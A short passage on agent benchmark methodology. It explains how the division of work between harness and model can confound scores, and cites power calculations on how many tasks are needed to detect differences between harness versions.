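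An evaluation should also state which decisions the harness makes for the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares different ways of dividing the work between the two. The differences between models disappeared when the harness handled every critical step, and became visible when the models had to do everything, including submitting the final records. But a weak model's score then reflected both poor decisions about faults and simple failures to copy out the records.

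A developer who claims that a new loop rule improves an agent should also rerun the old version. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time.
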